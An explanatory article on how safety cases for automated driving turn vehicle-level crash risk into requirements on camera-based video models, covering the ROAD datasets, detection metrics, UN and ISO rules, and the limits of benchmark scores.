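# Safety assurance for video models that recognise road users and their actions

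## How a driving system reads the road from video

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver. Such systems get much of their information from cameras. A neural network called a video model receives the camera frames in sequence and outputs which road users are present, where they are and what each is doing. Other software in the vehicle uses this output to choose a path and a speed.

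Driver assistance differs from an automated driving system (ADS), even when the two use similar networks. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), draws the line between Levels 2 and 3. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes Level 2 as a car that steers and controls its speed while the driver stays fully engaged, and classes Levels 3 to 5 as ADS. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. The line matters for a video model because the driver is responsible for catching its mistakes at Level 2, but nobody has that job while an ADS is driving.

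Developers design an ADS for a particular set of roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, treats a precise ODD as a prerequisite for safe automated driving. The ODD can change over time. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes deployments that start small, slow and local and later take in "entirely different capabilities". A video model's test result therefore applies to one version of the ODD and may be weak evidence of how the model will perform in the next.

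### From camera frame to brakes

Suppose an automated car is following a cyclist along a British street towards a junction where the traffic light is green. The cyclist keeps to the left, leaving room to pass, then puts out their right arm to signal that they intend to turn or move right.

The video model first detects objects by drawing a rectangle, or bounding box, around everything in each frame that resembles a road user or a traffic light, and scoring each possible label for it. Singh, Akrigg and colleagues (2021) built such a model and published it in *ROAD* with labelled videos from the streets of Oxford. For each candidate box, their network outputs four coordinates, a score for every label, and a score for whether the box contains an active road user. Software then discards the lowest-scoring boxes and, where several cover the same object, keeps the highest-scoring one.

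Tracking links the boxes from successive frames, so the system treats the cyclist in each frame as the same cyclist. Action recognition labels what the cyclist is doing, in this case moving away from the car and signalling right with an arm. Prediction software uses the track and the labels to estimate what the cyclist might do next. Without the arm signal, the cyclist would most likely ride straight on, but the signal means the cyclist will probably move across the car's path. The planner compares candidate paths and speeds against these predictions, drops the overtaking manoeuvre and requests braking, which a controller converts into brake pressure.

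The more accurate versions of the model that Singh and colleagues tested have a delay of four frames, which is a third of a second at the Oxford videos' 12 frames a second. A car at 36 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time, before prediction and planning add further delay. Braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 10 metres.

### Why one frame is not enough

A photograph of a cyclist with one arm out may show a signal, a stretch or someone pointing at a shop. Many of the label definitions in *ROAD* include conditions that a viewer cannot check from a still image. "Waiting to cross" applies to a person on a pavement who is stationary and faces the road, but someone walking briskly up to the kerb can look the same in a still. "Moving towards" and "moving away" depend on whether a distance is shrinking or growing. "Indicating left" covers a hand signal or a flashing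 lamp, and the lamp is dark in about half of the frames.

Traffic lights have the same difficulty. The *ROAD* list gives a light four states: red, amber, green and black, where black means no lamp is lit or a bag covers the signal. At a British pelican crossing, a flashing amber means drivers must give way to anyone still on the crossing, while a steady amber means stop. Labelled frame by frame, the flashing light would alternate between amber and black. The list has no entry for flashing, so some other part of the system would have to work out the meaning from that pattern.

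*ROAD-Waymo* (Khan, Teeti and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same labelling scheme to driving in several US cities, describes an action as a process with a beginning, a course and an end. Its annotators changed an agent's labels whenever the agent's behaviour changed in a meaningful way, typically after a few seconds. The number of frames a model takes in at once limits how much of this process it can use. Singh and colleagues trained their model on clips of eight frames because their graphics processors had limited memory. At 12 frames a second, each clip lasts two thirds of a second. An indicator flashes once or twice a second, so a clip holds roughly one flash.

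### Road events and tubes

Both datasets use the road event as their unit of description. A road event combines an agent (a road user or traffic light), its action and its location, which Singh and colleagues write as the triplet E = (Ag, Ac, Loc). The labels at the junction might be as follows.

| Agent | Action | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Moving away; indicating right | In vehicle lane |
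| Pedestrian | Waiting to cross | On left pavement |
| Car | Stopped; indicating left | In incoming lane; at junction |
| Vehicle traffic light | Green | (none) |

Each agent has exactly one type but may have several actions and locations at once. Traffic lights have no location label, but the scheme separates lights that apply to the automated vehicle from lights for other traffic. Annotators did not label parked vehicles, on the grounds that they do not affect the vehicle's decisions. That suits the research task, but a planner still has to steer around parked cars, so it needs data on them from another source.

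Location labels are categories defined from the automated vehicle's point of view. "In vehicle lane" means the vehicle's own lane and "in incoming lane" means a lane whose traffic should flow the other way, so the same stretch of road changes label when the vehicle turns. None of these labels gives a distance in metres, so a cyclist labelled "in vehicle lane" may be five or fifty metres ahead.

The scheme also allows far more events than any dataset contains. Singh and colleagues counted 1,620 possible triplets. For their experiments, they kept as classes the 68 that occurred at least once in every training, validation and test portion of the videos.

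A tube is the series of boxes that follows one agent through successive frames. Building one requires a measure of how well two boxes coincide, usually intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the box around the cyclist is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and in the next frame a box of the same size appears 10 pixels to the right. Each box covers 4,000 square pixels. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. If the box had moved 20 pixels, the shared area would be 2,000, the total 6,000 and the IoU 0.33.

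The linking procedure in *ROAD* runs frame by frame, as it must in a moving vehicle. Every detection in the first frame starts a tube. In each later frame, the program goes through the existing tubes in order of average score and gives each the strongest new detection whose IoU with the tube's latest box exceeds a minimum, which Singh and colleagues set at 0.5. Detections left over start new tubes, and a tube ends after a set number of frames without a match. Under this rule, the cyclist who moved 10 pixels stays in the same tube, but the one who moved 20 is treated as a new agent, and any evidence of a signal from the old tube is not carried over.

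Each tube then receives the labels with the highest average score over its whole length. Averaging smooths out flicker but gives little weight to an action that has just begun. If the cyclist rode straight for 30 frames and has been signalling for six, the signalling frames make up only a sixth of the average. That may be tolerable for scoring a finished video, but a planner needs the cyclist's current action and would have to rely on the scores from the last few frames.

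### Counting hits and misses

To judge a model, researchers compare its predicted boxes with reference boxes that people have drawn or checked. A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right label and overlaps a reference box enough, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size must share two thirds of their area to reach that threshold. A predicted box that doesn't match any reference box is a false positive, and a real object that no predicted box matches is a false negative. A false positive may make the car brake unnecessarily, and a false negative may mean it doesn't brake for a cyclist.

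How many there are of each depends on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores a detection. Khan (2023), in *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding*, gives the standard definitions of the two quantities that trade off against each other. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the model found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Take an invented test with ten cyclists in it:

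| Confidence threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Mean average precision (mAP) condenses such a table into one number. For each class, the evaluator ranks the detections by confidence, goes down the list, and averages the precision measured each time recall rises. If a test contains two cyclists and the ranked detections are correct, wrong, correct, then precision is 1 when the first cyclist is found and 2/3 when the second is, so the average precision is 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. If the only other class is pedestrians, with an average precision of 0.50, the mAP is 0.67. Frame mAP scores single boxes, while video mAP scores tubes and so also tests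 whether a model can follow an agent through time.

Singh and colleagues used this measure to test what extra frames contribute. When they replaced a network that processes each frame separately with one that combines neighbouring frames, frame mAP on their test videos rose from 22.0% to 25.4% for actions and stayed at 39.5% for agents. The gain is modest, but one would expect extra frames to help more with actions than with agents.

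Mean average precision (mAP) summarises a model's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a vehicle has to run at just one. Two models with the same mAP can miss very different numbers of cyclists at the threshold the engineers choose.

### What surrounds the video model

The chain from detection to braking describes a modular system, in which separate components pass each other results that an engineer can read. If the car fails to slow for the cyclist, the engineer can check whether the box was missing, the label was wrong or the plan was bad. In an end-to-end system, developers train one network, or a chain of networks as a single unit, to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Khan and colleagues cite DiffusionDrive, which generates the vehicle's trajectory with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images.

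Singh and colleagues objected in 2021 that networks which copy human drivers need enormous amounts of data, and that they learn to map scenes to controls without modelling the significant facts in the scene. The first objection has probably weakened as fleets have grown. The second matters for assurance because a tester cannot measure how many cyclists a network detects if it has no separate cyclist detector. Developers can make an end-to-end network output boxes and labels as well, but they then have to show that its driving depends on them. The existing evidence for video models applies most directly to modular systems.

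The research datasets use video from a single camera, but few deployed systems rely on just one. The car that recorded the Oxford videos carried six cameras, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and satellite positioning, but the annotators used only the front camera. Khan and colleagues also labelled front-camera images. Some engineers believe cameras are enough, since people drive by sight. Waymo, the US robotaxi operator, uses other sensors as well. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones, with overlapping views out to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, the news site Electrek reported in 2026, when the new system began driverless operation.

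Waymo (2026) describes what each of its sensors contributes. Lidar supplies its own light and adds accurate distances to the camera images, which matters most close to pedestrians and cyclists. Radar measures distance and speed in darkness, rain and snow. Microphones can pick up a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view. When dirt or weather limits a camera, lidar and radar provide a second source of data. The trade publication Automotive Dive explains that the system also compares live sensor data with detailed custom maps to work out exactly where the vehicle is.

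A vehicle with several kinds of sensor has more than one source for the presence and distance of objects, but it depends far more heavily on video for what road users and lights are signalling. If the video model misses the cyclist altogether, lidar and radar may still register a solid object moving at 15 km/h, but neither detects the colour of a lamp. A map can record where a traffic light stands but not which light is on, and lidar returns from an outstretched arm still need a model to interpret them as a signal.

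Regulators set their standard for the vehicle as a whole. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a safety case among the requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A parallel UN Regulation on approving such vehicles is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object.

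A competent driver who sees a cyclist put out an arm will hold back, but an automated car has only a box around the cyclist, a few labels and a score for each label to act on. What would its makers have to show before the car may depend on that output?

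## From acceptable crash risk to requirements on a video model

Legal requirements apply to the whole vehicle, and the manufacturer has to work out what they mean for the video model. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS), UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that the global text relies on a safety case and not on "a single, bright-line performance metric". Developers therefore have to derive for themselves how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

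### What the UN rules require

Under both texts, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures that find and control risks throughout the life of the product. UN News reports that auditors will check it. The manufacturer must also write the safety case, run the tests, and keep monitoring and reporting on its vehicles once they are in use. According to minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but two manufacturers could justify different miss rates for the same kind of car.

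The ADS must perform the whole dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. Under SAE International's taxonomy, that task includes detecting and responding to other road users. Paragraph 6.1.2.5 of the Regulation (4.1.2.5 in the global text) covers priority vehicles such as ambulances. A guidance proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would clarify that the ADS itself is always responsible for detecting and responding to these vehicles, and would delete examples in which remote staff intervene.

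The drafters are more flexible about police officers and others who direct traffic, whom the documents call road safety agents. In April the UK proposed guidance under which the ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to their instructions, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a road. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the manufacturer could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would accept handing control to a fallback user in the vehicle, where the system has one. The April summary lists lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs as ways of giving instructions, but not hand signals. An officer would probably use hand signals at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, and a video model would have to recognise them.

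The global regulation has existed since the June vote but does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement, which governs the regulation, should start adopting all or part of such a text into national law and must give written notice if they decide they cannot. China's delegate told a January meeting that China's own regulation would add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, belongs to an older agreement from 1958, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force until the period for objections ends in late January 2027. Objections from more than a fifth of the parties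 would block it, according to the United Nations notice. The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission (2022) issued.

Work on the UN texts has continued since June. The forum expects to adopt a guidance document in March 2027, and a new working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's work list includes priority vehicles, road safety agents and end-to-end systems. In October Japan suggested considering separate requirements for end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The US regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and the driving skills an ADS needs.

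### Harm with a fault and harm without one

Engineers use safety standards to turn requirements for a vehicle into requirements for its components. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable, a corrupted memory cell or a programmer's mistake. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how strictly they must develop and test the parts involved. The standard also gives target failure rates for hardware. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from mistakes that reviewers and testers can look for, so the standard relies on a disciplined development process instead.

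A trained network fits this scheme badly. A reviewer can compare a line of ordinary code with its specification, but no line in a video model defines a cyclist. The model's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. Conventional measures of test coverage don't help much either. For the most critical software, engineers use modified condition/decision coverage, which checks whether tests have shown each condition in a program's branches changing the outcome by itself. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) note in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* that this measure does not apply to neural networks and that ISO 26262 does not consider learned models. The code that runs a network has few branches, so a handful of images may exercise all of it without revealing the network's errors.

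A model that misses a cyclist may also be working as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality". For example, low sun behind a cyclist may wash out the image, so that the model reports nothing even though the camera, the computer and the code all work. In the standard's terms, the model has a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition. Developers have to search for such combinations, reduce the risk from them and justify the risk that remains.

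ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, a life cycle for datasets, and activities for checking the system in use. An annex describes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

The ISO document doesn't give detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk. ISO says this isn't possible because AI has too many different uses in vehicles and changes too fast. The document also doesn't cover hazard and risk analysis, so the developers of a video model have to get their starting figure from the engineers responsible for the vehicle. ISO already lists the 2024 edition for revision.

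### From a crossing to a pedestrian detector

Gauerhof and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, worked through one derivation in detail. They required the vehicle to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their operational design domain (ODD) was UK roads in daylight and variable weather. They assumed that people cross only at the crossing, and they counted anyone within a metre of it as about to cross. From this they derived five requirements on the detector.

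| Requirement on the detector | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 m away | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame, at 30 frames a second |
| Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position | The team judged this a sufficient safety margin |
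| Perform as required in every situation within the ODD | Outside the ODD, the vehicle changes to a fail-safe or manual mode |
| Perform as required despite defined component failures | Lenses get scratched and sensors degrade |

The first three requirements concern performance and the last two concern robustness. The 50-metre distance doesn't follow from the figures in the paper. At the braking rate the team assumed, 20 km/h every second, a car stops from 60 km/h in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking starts, but the paper mentions no delay. The longer distance is on the safe side for 60 km/h, but an engineer could not adapt it to a faster road without knowing how it was derived.

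The limit of 1 in 5 frames is also incomplete, because it doesn't include the number of frames to count over. A model that lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row would meet the limit over a 60-frame sequence, although the next component tolerates gaps of no more than one frame.

The team then wrote 14 requirements for the data. For example, the images must show the types of crossing found in the UK, and pedestrians at distances up to the one required for the stopping decision. Each labelled box must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary, because a box that cut off an arm could make a position error look acceptable.

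JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, failed many of these requirements. It had 25 videos of designated or signalised crossings but no British pelican crossings, fog or running pedestrians. The team also found no people with disabilities and little variety in skin colour. Most pedestrians were too close to the car for a test at 50 metres.

The trial detector also did poorly. The team measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, but 8% for those between 100 and 200 pixels. People who appear small in the image are mostly far away, so the detector was weakest at the distances that matter for stopping. When more than three quarters of such a person was hidden, the rate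 reached 62%. The team could not test the limit of 1 in 5 frames because they had no system for evaluating the detector on video sequences.

Detectors have improved since 2020, so these percentages do not show how well current ones perform. The gaps in the data are more instructive, because a developer who started from JAAD's own test images would have had no reason to look for pelican crossings or people 50 metres away. York researchers later built on this process in AMLAS, a method for assembling the machine-learning part of a safety case.

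### From missed stop signs to a benchmark score

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applied the newer document to stop signs for BSI, the British standards body. Engineers first use an analysis in line with ISO 26262 to set how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide that number by the number of stop signs along those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, how many detections the decision software needs, and how far away the car must begin to brake.

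The detector must therefore find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres of the sign, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. But Hawkins never states how many misses are permitted per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. If a car met 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles, a limit of one miss per 1,000 miles would allow it to miss 1% of signs. A limit of one miss per 100,000 miles would allow only 0.01%, and detecting the sign in 95% of frames might not be enough to meet it.

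Hawkins also limits false detections, since a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The requirement is that, where there is no sign, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this permits a false stop sign in 99 frames out of 100. Hawkins presumably meant that the detector must correctly report no sign in at least 99% of frames, but a supplier working to a contract might follow the literal wording.

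Next, Hawkins converts the three requirements into one benchmark figure, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and says that developers must justify the choice. They need to because a detector can reach this figure and still fail the safety requirement of detecting signs in 95% of frames. Suppose it finds 90% of the signs with no false positives, and misses the other 10% at every confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, but it detects signs in only 90% of frames. A developer would have to check recall separately, at the threshold the car will use.

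For robustness, the detector must keep the same score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and a further requirement is to have samples of every viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 sign types from German roads. If they were spread evenly, there would be about 30 images per combination, or fewer than one for each sign type. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and filled the gaps with synthetic ones, which then need separate evidence that they are realistic.

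People who took no part in developing the model created the dataset for the final check. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins wanted the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. Establishing that would require converting the haze setting into metres of visibility and finding out how well drivers do at the same visibility.

### Twelve frames to find a pedestrian

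A per-frame requirement matters only because of its effect on a whole encounter. For example, a car may be travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian standing in its path. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to react, the car covers 6.9 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 16.1 metres, so the car needs about 23 metres to stop.

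If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car has 17 metres to spare, which it covers in about 1.2 seconds. At 10 frames a second, the video model has 12 frames to find the pedestrian. If it misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 12 is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes against the same background, and whatever hid the person in one frame will probably still be there in the next. If misses were completely dependent, the model would miss one pedestrian in ten in all 12 frames and detect the others in every frame. The miss rate per frame would still be 10%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 12 frames would also be 10%.

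Real models should fall somewhere in between. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is hard to see, and the model misses these people in 90% of frames and everyone else in about 5.8%. The overall miss rate is again 10%. The chance of missing a hard-to-see pedestrian 12 times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%. Averaged over all pedestrians, the chance is 1.4%, so about one encounter in 70 would go wrong.

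A single detection may not be enough to make the car brake, because planners usually require several to avoid false alarms. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analysed the effect of such a requirement on an aircraft system that warns pilots taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The system confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 frames contain a detection. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying that rule to the pedestrian.

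| How misses occur (10% of frames in every case) | Chance of missing all 12 frames | Chance of fewer than 6 detections in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mostly with the 1 pedestrian in 20 who is hard to see | 1.4% | 5% |
| In every frame for 1 pedestrian in 10 | 10% | 10% |

Pai's target was a failure in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Pai calculated that a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image would meet this target if misses were independent from one image to the next. Pai then set the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The case in the middle row of the table meets the 10% requirement but fails 250 times as often as the target allows.

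Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, but argues that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, which testers must verify on realistic, correlated sequences. That works if testers measure failures over whole encounters, but a test of single images would miss the correlation between frames. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 2 encounters in 10,000, testers need about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure. Twelve frames of one approach count as one encounter. Pai's calculation for testing single images also requires independent samples, at least 26,393 of them, so neighbouring video frames would not qualify.

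A useful requirement for a car would therefore limit the failure rate per encounter and the longest run of missed frames. It would also set separate limits for groups that a model may recognise less reliably, such as children, people in dark clothing and people partly hidden by parked cars.

None of these derivations covers what a road user is doing. Recognising actions needs a different kind of requirement, such as a maximum time between a cyclist starting an arm signal and the model changing the cyclist's label. A model could meet every limit above and still send the planner the label "riding straight on" for a cyclist who is signalling a turn. The requirements also do not exclude impossible outputs, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. Expert rules are needed for that.

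### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Pai could start from a number published by aviation regulators, whose guidance allows one failure with minor effects per 1,000 flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram that splits a failure into its possible causes, to allocate missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves that share by assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two signs. Readers can dispute any of these steps because Pai states them all.

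The published automotive derivations give no such starting figure. Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that a car must stop, but do not say how often it may fail to. Pai finds that their paper gives only a limited account of how its figures follow from safety objectives. Hawkins describes the right kind of starting figure but does not give its value.

The UN rules use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. A July proposal for the guidance document, in GlobalAutoRegs, describes this as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. In practice, the manufacturer proposes the acceptable risk and an approval authority decides whether to accept the reasoning. Countries that don't approve vehicles in advance may test that reasoning only after something has gone wrong, for example through a recall.

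A manufacturer could work out how often the video model may miss a pedestrian from the crash risk it accepts for the vehicle. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it accepts one collision with an undetected pedestrian per 100 million kilometres. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 kilometres, that distance includes a million encounters, of which at most one can end in a collision. If lidar and radar catch 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the video model misses, the model can miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000.

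The inputs to this calculation are hard to defend. The number of encounters depends on the city and the time of day, so a change to the ODD changes the target. The share of missed pedestrians that the other sensors catch is probably the weakest figure, because heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at once. If lidar and radar caught only half of the pedestrians the model missed, the model could fail in at most one encounter in 500,000, a target 50 times stricter.

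### Requirements that fall behind the model

Even a well-founded target can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on vehicle perception. They use "requirements debt" to mean the backlog of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that nobody has corrected.

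The interviewees said that models, sensors and standards change faster than the documents about them. When developers retrain a model or add an ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, the written requirement may no longer match what the model does. A new camera changes the resolution or field of view, so engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors. If they postpone that work, the test evidence no longer matches the current vehicle. Regional differences create more work. An engineering manager recalled that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, was once the only one to satisfy, whereas individual countries now adjust the tests.

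The evidence comes from 16 interviews, mostly about the Swedish car industry. The interviews explain how requirements go wrong but cannot show how often they do, or whether any crash resulted. They suggest that a company that updates its software often will struggle to maintain the neat chain from hazard to requirement in the published examples.

One interviewee, a machine-learning engineer, said that the main requirement for a new version was that any regression should be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". That rule is sensible for raising an average score, but under it a new model could detect more pedestrians overall while detecting fewer at 50 metres, where the car has to decide whether to stop.

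## What benchmark scores measure and leave out

The average score that such a rule protects usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images or videos with an agreed scoring method. ROAD and ROAD-Waymo are benchmarks for road events. Khan and colleagues know of no other driving datasets with such dense labels for the actions of all road users.

### How people labelled the videos

For ROAD, Singh and colleagues selected 22 videos from a larger set of Oxford recordings, preferring busy scenes. The videos last 170 minutes in total and contain 122,000 frames. Annotators used software that copies each box and its labels into the next frame, so they only had to correct what had changed. They produced 560,000 boxes, which form about 7,000 agent tubes.

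Eighteen of the videos are for training a model and for validation, the checks developers make while still adjusting it. The test set has four videos, one each for sun, cloud, snow and night. They last about 28 minutes in total, so a few unusual streets could change the score noticeably.

ROAD-Waymo has 198,000 frames from 5.5 hours of driving in Phoenix, San Francisco and other US cities. Khan and colleagues took the boxes for road users from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. They found the traffic lights with a detector and corrected its boxes by hand. Professional annotators then labelled the actions and locations. Some videos were annotated twice and experts settled the disagreements, but the team reports no rate of agreement because it considers one hard to define for so many overlapping labels.

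The American scenes are more crowded, with about 20 labelled agents per frame compared with five in Oxford. ROAD++, a contest that uses both datasets, gives entrants 798 videos for training and validation and tests their models on another 202. The ROAD-Waymo test labels are secret and a server scores each entry, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test set.

### Reference scores and newer results

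On the ROAD-Waymo test set, YOLOv8, a detector that processes one frame at a time, reached a frame mAP of 31.6% for agents. The video models that Khan and colleagues tested reached 15% to 17% for agents, 13% to 14% for actions and 5% to 6% for whole events. A detected event counts only if its box, agent, action and location are all correct. Khan and colleagues chose these models as familiar reference points and stress that they are not the state of the art.

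The scores depend heavily on the dataset. When Singh and colleagues trained and tested the same type of video model on the Oxford videos, it reached about 24% for events. Scores for different tasks are not comparable either, because each task has its own list of classes. On the Oxford videos, one model scored higher on pairs of agent and action (36%) than on actions alone (32%). One reason is that "car indicating right" is a more uniform class than "indicating right", which mixes cars, buses and vans.

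Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell from the video what the automated vehicle itself was doing. One of their two models had these results:

| Vehicle's own action | Training frames | Average precision on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 88,000 | 98% |
| Stop | 21,000 | 96% |
| Turn left | 2,200 | 47% |
| Turn right | 1,800 | 42% |
| Move right | 800 | 15% |
| Move left | 600 | 6% |

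The training data had 35 times as many frames for "stop" as for "move left". Khan and colleagues also attribute the model's poor recognition of lane changes to their short duration and subtle visual cues. The mean score for the six actions is 51%, but few of the individual scores are close to it.

*Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a newer model that scored 63.8% on these actions in November 2026. The paper compares this with the 52.7% that the stronger of the two original models scored on the validation videos. The newer model builds on V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from unlabelled video. An automated vehicle can measure its own movements with its steering and wheel sensors, so the result is mainly useful as a sign of how well models recognise motion.

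Scores for detecting other road users have risen too. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 ROAD++ Challenge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average video mAP of 30.8% for agents, against 5.4% for the organisers' baseline. The team trained a separate detection model for each type of road user and added a second stream that processes brightened copies of the images. They acknowledge that the resulting system is too slow for a moving vehicle, but mAP does not measure speed.

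The AI City Challenge, another contest, tested how well models detected traffic objects across cities in 2026. The leaderboard in *DRAFE* (Agbobli, 2026) shows a top mAP of 47.5% under a strict rule that averages over several levels of overlap. At the usual overlap of 0.5, the same entry scored 62%. Its mAP was 61% for large objects but only 9% for small ones. A distant pedestrian is a small object in the image, but the published scores don't separate pedestrians from other small objects.

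### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors each process 100 images taken from a car travelling at 50 km/h, with one pedestrian in each image. Both find 90 of the pedestrians and make no false detections, so both have an average precision of 0.90.

Detector A misses ten people who are standing 80 metres ahead. With the reaction time and braking rate from the earlier example, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so the detector has another 57 metres, or about four seconds, to find them. Detector B misses ten people who have just stepped out 15 metres ahead. Braking can no longer prevent a collision, but detecting them immediately would reduce the impact speed to about 35 km/h. If neither detector B nor any other sensor finds them, the car hits them at 50 km/h.

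Reporting recall by distance would show the difference. If 20 of the 100 pedestrians were within 23 metres, detector A's recall in that range would be 100% and detector B's would be 50%.

Real detectors probably resemble detector A more often, since distant people are small and hard to see. A low mAP can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. Khan and colleagues' labels include road users at great distances, and many of the misses behind their low scores may be people and vehicles too far away to matter yet.

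Some errors that lower the score would barely affect the driving. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to tell medium vehicles from large ones, which are separate classes in ROAD-Waymo. If a model labels a medium van "large", the evaluator counts a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, although the car should brake for the van either way. Contradictory labels, on the other hand, can have little effect on the score. Because mAP scores each label separately, a model that labels a red light both red and green gets full credit for "red" and one false positive for "green".

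### Flicker and late detection

Frame mAP does not depend on the order of the frames, so a detector that misses a cyclist in every tenth frame can score the same as one that misses the cyclist for one full second in every ten. Tracking software can easily fill in single missing frames, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during a one-second gap.

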